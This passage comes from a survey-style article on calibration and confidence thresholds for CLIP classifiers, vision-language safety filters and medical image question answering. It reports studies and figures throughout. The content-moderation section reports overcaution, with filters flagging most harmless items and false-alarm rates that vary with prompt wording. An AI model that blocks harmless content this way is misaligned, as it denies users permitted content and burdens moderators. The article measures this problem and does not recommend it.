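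When overall accuracy is the same, the model with the S-shaped curve has an advantage because it can sort its predictions into a group that is nearly always right and a group that is nearly always wrong. This ability doesn't depend on calibration. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 96% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.2 and are right 4% of the time. Replacing 0.8 with 0.96 and 0.2 with 0.04 makes the model perfectly calibrated but doesn't change the order of its predictions, so a reviewer who takes the lower half gets exactly the same images.

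The experiments also support a weaker claim than the theory does. Huang and colleagues tested FeatureClipping, an existing calibration method, on six datasets with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. It lowered AUROC on textures and birds and raised it on the other four, and the average rose slightly from about 0.78. So calibration did little to improve the ranking, as in the tests by Lafon and colleagues, but it didn't generally harm it.

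Their method is more persuasive than the argument for it. A small network with fewer than 21,000 parameters takes CLIP's logits, the image embedding and the text embedding of the predicted class as input. It outputs one positive number, and the method multiplies all the image's logits by that number. This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image, except that a number above 1 raises the confidence instead of lowering it.

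Because each image has its own multiplier, the method can reorder predictions in a way that a single temperature can't. For example, if one image has two classes 3 logits apart, its confidence is 95%, and if another has two classes 2 logits apart, its confidence is 88%. If the network gives the first a multiplier of 0.5 and the second 1.2, their confidences become 82% and 92%, so the reviewer now checks the first image before the second.

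The network learns from 16 labelled images per class. The first part of its loss pulls confidence towards the S-shaped curve. The second part raises confidence in CLIP's correct predictions and spreads the probabilities evenly over the classes when CLIP is wrong. The table gives AUROC for CLIP's own confidence, for the network trained with only the second part of the loss, and for the full method.

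| Dataset | CLIP's confidence | Without the S-shaped curve | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.762 | 0.795 | 0.802 |
| Flowers | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.650 | 0.778 | 0.788 |
| Aerial images (RESICS45) | 0.779 | 0.794 | 0.808 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.813 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| Birds | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

On average, about 85% of the improvement remained without the S-shaped curve. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training a network to recognize CLIP's wrong predictions, much as ViLU does. With the same 16 labels per class, ViLU had an AUROC of 0.723 on satellite images, so the simpler network appears to make better use of few labels.

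The advantage almost vanished on new classes. When Huang and colleagues trained the network on some of a dataset's classes and tested it on the others, AUROC rose by 0.001 to 0.010. Someone who often changes the list of classes would have to label new examples each time or accept roughly the ranking CLIP already gives.

The S-shaped target also changes what a threshold means. Suppose a user wants to accept only predictions that are at least 95% likely to be right. If the network matched the satellite setting's curve exactly, the user should set the threshold at about 0.78 instead of 0.95. In practice, they would need labelled examples to find the right threshold.

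### One threshold, unequal answer rates

A user can set a threshold without labels by basing it on how many images reviewers can handle. If they can check 20% of the images, the user scores a sample of unlabelled images and picks the threshold that accepts the top 80%. This controls the answer rate but not the error rate, and the model may still answer a larger share of some kinds of images than others.

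Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured how uneven the answer rates become on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to identify the type of bird, and the four groups are the combinations of bird and background. Setting the threshold at the 960th highest score among 1,199 unlabelled images gives a target answer rate of 80%.

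The researchers compared the maximum logit with the margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. With two classes, the margin ranks images in exactly the same order as softmax confidence, so its results also show how that more common score would perform. They repeated the test on NICO++, which has 60 object categories in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, and used the contexts as the groups.

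In the table, the gap is the overall answer rate minus the answer rate of the least-answered group, in percentage points. The error rate is the selective risk over all groups, in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Gap, margin | Gap, maximum logit | Error rate, margin | Error rate, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OpenAI's CLIP | 13.3 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Waterbirds | LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
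| Waterbirds | SigLIP | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| NICO++ | OpenAI's CLIP | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| NICO++ | LAION CLIP | 7.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| NICO++ | SigLIP | 9.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

Using the margin to decide which predictions to defer, LAION's CLIP answered 82% of the Waterbirds images overall but only 60% of those in the least-answered group. The gap grows as the user defers more predictions, from 13 points at a target answer rate of 90% to 27 points at 70%.

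A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap. A larger version of OpenAI's CLIP classified 95% of the Waterbirds images correctly, compared with 84.5% for the smaller one, but its gap was 32 points.

A good score should produce somewhat different answer rates across groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the model is right on 95% of one and 70% of the other. A perfect score would accept all the correct predictions and no others, so the answer rates would be 95% and 70%. The second group would be 12.5 points below the overall rate, but nobody would want to close that gap by accepting the group's wrong predictions.

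But this doesn't explain the whole gap on Waterbirds. Even among correct predictions, a randomly chosen bird on the usual background for its type had a larger margin than a randomly chosen bird on the other background 67% to 72% of the time. A correct prediction for a duck in a forest was therefore more likely to go to a reviewer than one for a duck on a lake.

To test whether the background was responsible, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds. Swapping land for water, or the reverse, changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as swapping backgrounds of the same type. The average of the two highest logits changed by nearly the same amount for both kinds of swap. The pasted birds may look odd in ways that affect the model, but the result fits the difference between the two scores. If a new background lowers the "waterbird" logit by 1 and raises the "landbird" logit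 by 1, the margin falls by 2 and the maximum logit by only 1.

The maximum logit reduced the gap on Waterbirds for all three models but raised the overall error rate. For OpenAI's CLIP, it would let through about 190 more errors in every 10,000 images. Adding random noise to the margin also evens out the answer rates, because acceptance then depends less on the image, so noise can serve as a baseline for judging whether the extra errors are justified. At the same gap on Waterbirds, the maximum logit had an error rate 2 to 3 points lower than noise did.

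On NICO++, using the maximum logit was a poor tradeoff. It raised the overall error rate by about 4 points and the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, the gap didn't shrink, and adding noise to the margin did at least as well on both measures. For the other two models, the maximum logit did about as well as adding noise. These results agree with the maximum logit's low AUROC in the tests by Dong and colleagues, most of which also involved many classes.

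Overall error rates can hide problems in one group. Among the Waterbirds predictions accepted using OpenAI's CLIP and the margin, 9.8% were wrong overall, but 28.1% were wrong in the worst group. Sahoo and colleagues calculated that this group's error rate would be 22.7% if acceptance depended only on whether a prediction was right, with the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions accepted. The group's difficulty therefore accounts for most of its 28.1% error rate, but not all of it.

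A user can check for unequal answer rates without knowing any correct answers, provided they know which group each image belongs to. For roof photographs, the groups might be the camera, the season or the town. Let $A_g$ be the chance that a random image from group $g$ has a higher score than a random image from outside it, and let $\pi_g$ be the group's share of all images. Sahoo and colleagues show that the group's shortfall, averaged over all overall answer rates from 0 to 100%, is

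$$(1-\pi_g)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - A_g\right)$$

If a town supplies 11% of the photographs and $A_g$ is 0.35, the town's answer rate is on average about 13 percentage points below the overall rate. The shortfall at the threshold in use may be larger or smaller, but the user can measure it directly.

If the answer rates differ between towns, the user could make them equal by using unlabelled photographs to set a separate threshold for each town. But lowering the threshold for a town where the model makes more mistakes would also mean accepting more of those mistakes, and the user would need labelled photographs from that town to find out how many.

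## Filtering unsafe content by a model's score

Online platforms and AI services also use confidence thresholds to filter content. A common filter asks a multimodal chat model whether an item is safe, turns the answer into a risk score, and blocks the item if the score is too high. The score can depend heavily on how the question is worded. A threshold that keeps the rate of wrongful blocking to about 5% on one collection can produce a rate more than three times as high on another.

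### How an answer becomes a score

The filter gives the model an image, sometimes with text, and instructions that specify the answer's format. For Llama Guard, a family of safety models, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the first line must be "safe" or "unsafe". *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google image filter in which the model checks whether the image violates a written policy and must start its answer with "Yes" or "No".

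The filter uses only the probabilities for the first token of the answer. If the labels are "U" for unsafe and "S" for safe, it applies a softmax to the logits of these two tokens and ignores all others. The resulting probability of "U" is the unsafe score, $p_U$. The two probabilities always add up to 1, even if the model would probably have started its answer with another word.

The simplest filter blocks everything above one threshold. A platform with moderators can use two thresholds. Suppose a review has a loss of 1, letting an unsafe item through has a loss of 20, and blocking a safe one has a loss of 5. The expected loss is then $20\,p_U$ for passing an item and $5\,(1-p_U)$ for blocking it. To minimize expected loss, the platform should pass items that score below 0.05, block those above 0.80 and send the rest to a moderator. As with the earlier cost rule, this works only if the score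 is close to the true probability.

### Fifteen wordings of one question

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested whether it is. They ran seven open models on two benchmarks. The models have 4 to 30 billion parameters and include versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. UnsafeBench has 2,037 test images, 38% of them unsafe. HoliSafe-Bench has 4,031 image-text pairs, 43% of them unsafe.

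Every item was tested with fifteen differently worded prompts, all of which asked for the same decision and required "U" or "S" as the first token. Five allowed nothing after the label, five allowed a short explanation, and five an explanation in a set format.

An item's score had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of this variation came from simple paraphrasing, since 87% of the variance was among wordings with the same kind of output format.

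Suppose a filter blocks everything with a score of at least 0.5, and someone posts a photograph of a man holding a kitchen knife. Three wordings of the question give it scores of 0.82, 0.45 and 0.34, a standard deviation of about 0.2. The filter blocks the photograph under the first wording and passes it under the other two.

The wordings disagreed on real items in much the same way. For the tenth of items whose scores varied most across wordings, an average of five or six of the fifteen wordings disagreed with the majority. Individual wordings were wrong 44% to 53% of the time on these items, compared with 13% to 40% on the tenth that varied least. A platform could therefore use disagreement between wordings to find doubtful items without labels. But picking the items whose average score was closest to 50% was usually a better way to choose which ones to review.

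Text filters are also sensitive to wording. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 text items from seven benchmarks. One benchmark includes harmless requests that tend to make models overcautious. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of these, but only 49% after Hu reworded the instructions. On another benchmark, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate from 25% to 6% but raised the share of harmful items it missed from 12% to 30%.

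### Worse than always answering 50%

Weng and colleagues judged the scores mainly by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which temperature scaling minimises. NLL is the average of $-\log p$ over all items, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true label. Lower is better, and a filter that always outputs 50% has an NLL of 0.693.

For each model and benchmark, Weng and colleagues ranked the fifteen wordings by NLL and took the middle one as typical. That wording did worse than always predicting 50% on all 14 pairs of model and benchmark, and on 8 of them even the best wording did worse.

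A model can be right most of the time and still have a worse NLL than a constant prediction, because confident errors raise NLL sharply. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 images and is always 99% confident. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 4.6, so the average is about 1.16.

Gemma 3 was more extreme. With its middle wording on UnsafeBench, it was right 75% of the time, with an average confidence of 99% and an NLL of 2.47. Nearly all of that loss came from its errors, which averaged about 9.8 each, equivalent to giving the true label a probability of about 1 in 18,000. A moderator who checked only the decisions with a confidence of 0.9 or less would see about one in eighteen of its errors.

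Across the 14 pairs, the middle wording's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. In most of them, its scores still ranked unsafe items above safe ones more than half the time, which a constant score can't do, so the NLL result mainly shows that the scores are poor probabilities.

Hu's text models were overconfident too. Their optimal temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, compared with about 1.55 for one of the CLIP models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports overconfidence in nine language models built for moderation.

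A model can also make mostly one kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items in Hu's tests and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. Temperature scaling can't correct this bias, because it moves every score towards 50% without moving any across it. The platform would have to change the threshold or shift all the logits, and would normally need labels to know by how much.

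### Averaging the wordings

A platform without labels can ask the model the question in several wordings and average the scores. The knife photograph's average is 0.54, so under the two thresholds above, the platform would send it to a moderator. The platform would have blocked the photograph if it had used only the score from the first wording.

Averaging reduces overconfidence when the wordings disagree. If an unsafe image gets 0.98 from one wording and 0.02 from another, the NLL penalties are 0.02 and 3.91, an average of 1.97. The averaged score is 0.50, which has a penalty of 0.69. Because the logarithm is concave, the NLL of the averaged score is never higher than the average NLL of the separate wordings.

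That guarantee doesn't extend to the best wording, but the average of all fifteen had a lower NLL than the best one on 13 of the 14 pairs. This is a strong result because Weng and colleagues found the best wording using the test labels, which a platform couldn't do. The average also had a lower ECE than the best wording on 10 pairs. It helped less with ranking, where its AUROC was higher than the median for single wordings on only 9 pairs.

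Averaging over fifteen wordings takes fifteen queries per item. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that one open model processed about 49 posts a minute when it received a platform's full policy with each post. Fifteen separate queries would cut that to about three posts a minute, although reusing the model's processing of the image would save some of the work. A typical set of three wordings still achieved 60% of the NLL improvement from averaging all fifteen, and a typical set of seven achieved 83%.

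Batch calibration needs only one query and no labels. It subtracts the batch's average gap between the "U" and "S" logits from each item's gap. This can correct a general bias towards one label, but it doesn't shrink the differences between items, so extreme scores can remain. It lowered the average NLL for one randomly chosen wording only from 1.37 to 1.28, while averaging the fifteen wordings gave 0.68.

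### Calibrating one wording with labels

A platform that has labelled images can get better scores from a single query. Weng and colleagues used UnsafeBench's 8,109 labelled training images to choose a wording and a correction together. The possible corrections were none, temperature scaling, Platt scaling (which multiplies the logit gap by one number and adds another) and isotonic regression (which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises). They also fitted a correction to the fifteen-wording average, then tested everything on both benchmarks without refitting.

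The table gives averages over the seven models. ECE, in percent, here compares the unsafe score with the share of items that are unsafe.

| Score | Queries per item | NLL, UnsafeBench | ECE, UnsafeBench | NLL, HoliSafe-Bench | ECE, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 11.9 | 0.693 | 7.0 |
| One random wording | 1 | 1.218 | 21.2 | 1.528 | 24.9 |
| Average of fifteen | 15 | 0.624 | 10.9 | 0.743 | 16.3 |
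| One wording, calibrated | 1 | 0.546 | 4.2 | 0.680 | 13.3 |
| Average of fifteen, calibrated | 15 | 0.566 | 4.9 | 0.651 | 9.7 |

On UnsafeBench, which supplied the labels, the single calibrated wording had a lower NLL than the calibrated average for all seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, the calibrated average had the lower NLL for six of the seven. This reversal is less certain than it looks, because only four of the six differences were clearly larger than sampling error and Gemma 3 accounts for about half of the average advantage.

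Without labels to calibrate it, even the average score across fifteen wordings did worse on HoliSafe-Bench than predicting 50% for every item. A platform that can label a sample of its own content should therefore calibrate the score from a single wording, which also takes one query per item instead of fifteen. If the labeled content comes from elsewhere, calibrating the average makes more sense.

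Choosing a wording by its NLL before correcting it can lead to a very poor choice. For Gemma 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the wording with the lowest NLL on the training images ranked safe images above unsafe ones more often than not. With this wording, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 59% of the images, but the NLL was still the lowest because the model was less confident in its errors.

A calibrated score also depends on the benchmark's share of unsafe items. About 40% of UnsafeBench's training images are unsafe, but when Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, they judged only 2.7% unsafe. If safe and unsafe items otherwise look the same in both places, an item with a calibrated score of 80%, just enough for automatic blocking at the costs above, would have only about a 14% chance of being unsafe on Bluesky.

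### A 5% false-alarm limit on new data

Platforms can instead choose a threshold that limits false alarms, which are safe items flagged as unsafe. Weng and colleagues set thresholds to catch as many unsafe UnsafeBench training images as possible while flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. They then applied the same thresholds to both test sets. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the seven models.

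| Score | False alarms, UnsafeBench | Unsafe items caught, UnsafeBench | False alarms, HoliSafe-Bench | Unsafe items caught, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording chosen for the limit | 5.9 | 30.7 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Average of fifteen | 6.0 | 29.7 | 17.4 | 40.7 |
| One wording, calibrated | 5.1 | 28.3 | 19.5 | 44.8 |
| Average of fifteen, calibrated | 6.0 | 29.7 | 17.4 | 40.7 |

False alarms slightly exceeded the limit on new UnsafeBench images, and the filters missed about 70% of the unsafe ones. On HoliSafe-Bench, false alarms were more than three times the limit.

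Calibrating the average didn't change which items the filter flagged in this test, because the correction kept the scores in the same order and the threshold moved with them. Better-calibrated probabilities therefore don't make the filter any more likely to stay within a false-alarm limit on new data.

The false-alarm rate is calculated only from safe items, so the higher share of unsafe items on HoliSafe-Bench can't explain the failure. Safe items there must have received high scores more often. One possible reason is that the model was judging images together with text instead of images alone. The benchmarks may also define "unsafe" differently. When Google relabelled part of UnsafeBench under its own policies for *ShieldGemma 2*, the number of images labelled unsafe fell sharply.

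Individual models also differ widely from the averages. With the fifteen-wording average, the false-alarm rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 2.6% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 27.0% for the largest. A platform that knows only its UnsafeBench results can't predict whether its own false-alarm rate will rise or fall.

### What a missed limit costs

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 270 are unsafe, the same proportion as on Bluesky. If the filter flags 5% of safe posts, the most the limit allows, and catches 30% of unsafe ones, it flags about 490 safe posts and 80 unsafe ones. At the rates measured on HoliSafe-Bench for the fifteen-wording average, it flags about 1,690 safe posts and 110 unsafe ones.

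If every flagged post goes to a moderator, the workload rises from about 570 posts to 1,800, and only 6% of the 1,800 are unsafe. With a fixed number of moderators, posts would wait longer or get less attention. If the filter blocks posts automatically, it blocks about 30 more unsafe posts but also about 1,200 more safe ones, whose authors may have to appeal to get them back.

Real posts may be easier than benchmark items. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, models that received Bluesky's full policy and chose a label directly did much better. The open model Gemma 4 flagged about 25 of the 973 safe posts (2.6%) and caught two thirds of the unsafe ones, though the second figure is rough because the sample had only 27 unsafe posts. But 58% of the posts it flagged were safe. Including detailed rules in the question roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, so a platform should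 probably add such rules before adjusting the scores.

Filters built for moderation don't necessarily solve the problem. The four that Hu tested had false-alarm rates of 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models, but one missed half of the harmful items. Majumdar and colleagues found that a version of Llama Guard did much worse on the random Bluesky posts than the general model it was built from.

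The decision to use moderators also depends on whose losses the platform counts. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict when a moderation model is wrong, and sent the doubtful cases to people. They estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, and set the cost of a review at 64% of that. By the earlier rule, the platform should then accept any model decision that is more than 36% likely to be right. Counting the harm to people who see unsafe content or whose posts are wrongly removed would raise that threshold and send more cases to moderators.

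A platform can tell without labels that a filter has badly missed its limit if it knows roughly how rare unsafe posts are. In the example, the filter should flag about 6% of all posts but flags 18%. Since only 2.7% of posts are unsafe, most of the flagged ones must be safe. Labelling 300 random posts would give a direct estimate of the share of safe posts that the filter flags. About 290 of the 300 would be safe, and the filter would flag about 50 of them instead of the expected 15.

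Missed posts are much harder to measure, since the same 300 posts would include only about eight unsafe ones. To find 100 unsafe posts by random sampling, the platform would have to label about 3,700.

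## Stated confidence in medical image question answering

A medical model's confidence usually goes to a person, whereas a content filter acts on its score automatically. Suppose a clinician asks a multimodal chat model whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the model answers "Yes" with 95% confidence. The clinician can rely on that answer or read the scan as carefully as they would without it. An accurate confidence figure would help them decide how to divide their time. In tests, however, medical answers were right much less often than their stated confidence implied, and wrong answers often came with nearly the same confidence as right ones.

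### Three sources of confidence

For a yes-or-no question, calculating confidence from the token probabilities takes the least compute. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses the first token, as the safety filters do, but adds up the probabilities of the variants of "Yes" and, separately, of "No" among the five most probable tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.15, the confidence in "Yes" is 0.80/0.95, or 84%.

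Measuring confidence from token probabilities takes no extra output, but the model's provider has to reveal them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could not get usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

Token probabilities also work badly for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The first token is then part of the reasoning rather than the answer, and the chest X-ray study had to leave one such model out of its confidence analysis. Reading the probability at the final answer instead doesn't help much. Once the model has written that the answer is C, the next "C" is nearly certain, even if the reasoning was weak. In open-ended answers, phrases with the same meaning, such as "left pleural effusion" and "fluid around the left lung", split the probability between them, so a low probability may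 only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways.

A user can ask any chat model for a numerical confidence along with its answer, or show the model its answer in a second query and ask how likely it is to be right. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) uses the second method for medical images. Its prompts ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, and it averages the replies to four wordings of the question.

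Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. On one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%. Rounding limits how finely a clinician can use a confidence threshold to choose which answers to check. If 60 of 100 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, the threshold will select either all 60 or none of them.

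The third source is agreement between repeated answers. A program asks the same question perhaps twenty times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 14 of 20 answers name pneumonia, the confidence is 70%. This method suits open-ended questions and needs no token probabilities, but the program needs a way to judge which answers are equivalent. And if a model misreads a scan the same way every time, its wrong answer gets a confidence of 100%.

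Repeated short answers need not take much more output than a single answer with a stated confidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that ten short answers to a closed-ended question, such as one with a yes-or-no answer, took about 29 output tokens in total, compared with 26 for a single answer with a stated confidence. For open-ended questions, the figures were 72 and 40. Asking for written reasoning raised the total for ten answers to about 1,450 tokens. These counts exclude the computation needed to process the image, which a system may have to repeat for every answer.

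### How overconfident are medical answers?

Byun and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, none built specifically for medicine. The questions came from three public collections of medical images (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019) and covered topics such as the type of scan, the organ and any abnormality. The researchers used a language model to mark the answers and calculated confidence from twenty repeated answers per question.

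| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 56.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 60.5 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 65.1 | 95.4 |
| InternVL3, 2 billion | 55.4 | 77.4 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 61.8 | 81.1 |
| InternVL3, 38 billion | 54.9 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 43.4 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion | 47.2 | 75.1 |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were no less overconfident than smaller ones. The largest Qwen3-VL was about 9 points more accurate than the smallest, but its confidence was also about 9 points higher. Overconfidence was greater for open-ended questions than for closed-ended ones.

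Changing the prompt did little to improve the calibration of stated confidence. Byun and colleagues tried asking for reasoning first, threatening a penalty for confident mistakes, and asking for several guesses with a probability for each. Only the last helped consistently, and for open-ended questions it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by just six percentage points, from 42% to 36%.

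*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study first presented at a 2025 conference, found much the same for stated confidence on 1,179 closed-ended questions. The ECEs of its four models ranged from 26% to 44%. The AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, so using stated confidence to choose which answers to check was hardly better than choosing at random. The worst calibrated model, LLaVA-Med, was trained on biomedical material, and Du and colleagues suggest that specialised training may harm calibration. The evidence for that is thin, since the best calibrated model, MedVLM-R1, was also a medical model.

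### What calibration repairs

The simplest fix is Platt scaling, fitted to labelled questions. The table shows its effect on the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the study by Byun and colleagues. Calibration error here is like ECE, except each bin holds the same number of predictions. The last column adds a signal from the image, explained below.

| Questions and source of confidence | Calibration error before (%) | Calibration error after (%) | AUROC before and after | AUROC with image signal |
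|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended, repeated answers | 18 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Closed-ended, stated | 24 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Open-ended, repeated answers | 29 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Open-ended, stated | 42 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The repair looks even better when measured by ordinary ECE, which is about 4% for stated confidence on both kinds of question. It probably looks better because the repaired confidences fall into so few bins that opposite errors cancel.

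Platt scaling leaves the order of the predictions, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, so confidence that ranked answers poorly before calibration still does afterwards. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 closed-ended questions and states 95% confidence for nearly all of them. If each error adds 5 to the loss and each review adds 1, the threshold for accepting an answer is 80%. Before calibration, the clinician accepts all 100 answers, and the 40 errors produce a loss of 200. After calibration, nearly every confidence is about 60%, so the clinician reviews every answer. This halves the loss to 100, but the model saves the clinician no work.

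Improving the order takes new information. Byun and colleagues generated ten answers from the original scan and ten from a slightly altered copy. They compared the two sets to get a score $h$ that is higher when the answer seems less grounded in the image. If $c$ is the original confidence, the new one is

$$\sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are numbers fitted to labelled questions. Over all eight models, this raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. It did less for closed-ended questions, where the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" was a more useful signal. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, using that difference in place of the image score raised AUROC by another 15 points.

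Fitting on 10 to 25 labelled questions gave most of the benefit, and the results levelled off at 100 to 200. Numbers fitted on one of the three collections also worked fairly well on the others, though all three contain similar questions about similar scans.

Du and colleagues tried to improve stated confidence without fitting anything. Their prompts warn the model that it will be punished for confident mistakes, then challenge its answer or ask it to explain. A separate language model reads the exchange and gives a new confidence. ECE fell by 8 to 18 points, but AUROC was still only 0.55 to 0.59. The separate model never sees the scan, so it can judge whether the explanation is coherent but not whether the scan supports it.

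### Training a model to state its confidence

A more ambitious fix is to retrain the model. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had the model answer each training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target for its stated confidence. If seven of the ten were correct, the target was 70%. They repeated this with a black image in place of the scan, and with different wrong options, so that the model would state lower confidence when it lost evidence it needed.

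The table shows the results for MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model from Google. Retraining used questions from OmniMedVQA and none from the other two sets.

| Test questions | Accuracy before / after (%) | ECE before / after (%) | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5 / 80.5 | 14.6 / 18.4 | 0.63 / 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5 / 46.3 | 44.5 / 9.7 | 0.53 / 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8 / 23.4 | 65.6 / 18.4 | 0.49 / 0.51 |

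On questions like those in its training, the retrained model's confidence became a very good indicator of its mistakes, though ECE got slightly worse. The improvement outweighs the worse ECE, which Platt scaling could probably lower without changing how answers rank by confidence. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, ECE fell by 47 points, but confidence still didn't help identify wrong answers, and none of the methods that Senoglu and colleagues compared did noticeably better than chance. A clinician with difficult cases would see lower stated confidence from the retrained model but would still have to check every answer.

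### Combining token probabilities with stated confidence

Token probabilities and stated confidence often disagree, and Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, tried to use the disagreement. They tested seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about images, none of them a medical set. For each question they recorded the token probability $p$ of the chosen option and its stated probability $s$, and calculated how well the two agree:

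$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-s)^2}{\tau}\right)$$

The agreement is 1 when $p$ and $s$ are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\tau$. A logistic formula then combines $p$, $s$ and the agreement with two measures of how strongly the token probabilities favour one option. The formula can give any of these five signals a weight near zero but not a negative one, so a stronger signal can't lower the confidence in an answer. The last step shifts all the confidences so that their average matches the model's accuracy. Setting the weights and the shift requires labelled questions.

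Combining token probabilities with stated confidence improved calibration a lot in many cases. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many academic and professional fields, InternVL3.5-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 51% from token probabilities, 42% from stated confidence and 2% from the two combined. On the easier MMBench, the corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were 4%, 38% and 2%.

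These figures compare a calibrated combination with two uncalibrated sources, so they don't show how much combining the sources contributed. Platt scaling of the stated confidence alone might have done nearly as well. The effect on ranking was mixed. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, token probabilities 0.50 and the combination 0.60, so stated confidence alone would have been better for choosing which answers to check.

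### OmniMed-Jev

Tang and Chen (October 2026) argue in *OmniMed-Jev* that much of the problem lies in writing a medical decision as text. Token probabilities then describe the next piece of wording rather than the diagnosis. Their model, which has the same name as the paper, receives an image, a question and a list of possible answers. A small added network scores each answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, using the same $-\log p$ penalty as temperature scaling.

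For comparison, Tang and Chen trained the same underlying model on the same images to write its answers. They calculated its confidence by taking the probability of the full text of each listed answer and rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Task | Model that writes answers | OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying organs and tissues | 26 | 8 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 30 | 1 |
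| Counting blood cells | 42 | 4 |
| Heart and retina measurements | 13 | 9 |

Accuracy was about the same on every task except counting, where the model that writes its answers did better.

The reconstructed confidence makes this comparison hard to interpret. In counting, the answer with the highest reconstructed probability was wrong all 126 times, yet the model's written counts were off by only about 2 on average. The reconstruction evidently didn't measure confidence in the written answer. The chest X-ray result may have the same flaw. The two models' written or selected findings were about equally good, but the selective risk averaged over all answer rates was 25% for the reconstruction and 1% for OmniMed-Jev. A difference that large suggests the reconstruction often gave the highest probability to answers the model wouldn't have written.

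OmniMed-Jev also learned from labelled images that came from the same sources as the test images. Tang and Chen did not test it on images from other sources, and they say the results are not evidence of clinical readiness. The low ECEs suggest what training can achieve, but a clinic with a new kind of scan and no labels cannot use them to judge how reliable the model's confidence would be on its own images.

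### Why chat models are overconfident

Tang and Chen also blame instruction tuning, which trains a text-continuing model to follow requests. They cite earlier studies to argue that it raises accuracy but inflates confidence. Their experiment doesn't test this, because both of their models started from the same instruction-tuned model.

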